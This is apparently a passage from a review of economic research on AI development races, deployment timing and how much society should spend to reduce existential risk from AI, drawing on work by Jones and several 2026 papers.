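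The model's conclusions depend on market structure. Restricting computing power can backfire when there are only a few competitors, because they would have spent some of it on safety. The argument for racing at a loss also holds only if a catastrophe would hit the losers as hard as the winner. If most of the damage fell on the firm that caused it, that firm would have a much stronger reason to be careful.

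Competition can make firms deploy AI too early or too late. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms deploy too early when being first brings a large advantage, and that this is more likely when their technologies are similar. But a firm can also learn from its rivals' experiments without paying for them. If this learning matters more than being first, firms wait too long and too few enter the market.

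*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into impatience, harm that falls on others, and the contest for a prize. These need different remedies, since making a firm pay for the harm it does to others would not stop it racing for the prize. The paper also describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share the risk of disaster. Low risk leads them to race perpetually, but high risk rules this out, which is a more hopeful result than that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. However, firms find it harder to hold back together when they can hide their capabilities from each other.

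There is some evidence that people behave as these theories suggest. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, so their attitude to risk alone can't explain what they did. A company with lawyers, investors and a safety team may behave differently.

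### How much society should spend

Private developers may spend too little on safety, and *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates how much would be enough. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger is spread over the next two decades, this could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

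A developer deciding for itself would not make this calculation, because it would count its own losses but not the value of other people's lives. Even without counting future generations, Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios considered.

The 5% figure depends on the spending being effective, since it is roughly what it would be worth paying to remove a 1% risk entirely. If the spending could remove only a tenth of that risk, the same arithmetic would justify about 0.5% of GDP a year, and if nobody knew how to reduce the risk, it would justify only the research needed to find out. Jones is also concerned about the misuse of AI. Gilson (2026) reports that one of the two worst cases Jones describes is a person using AI to create something like a deadly virus. A perfectly aligned AI that did whatever its user wanted would make that danger worse,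 so some of the money would have to go to preventing misuse.
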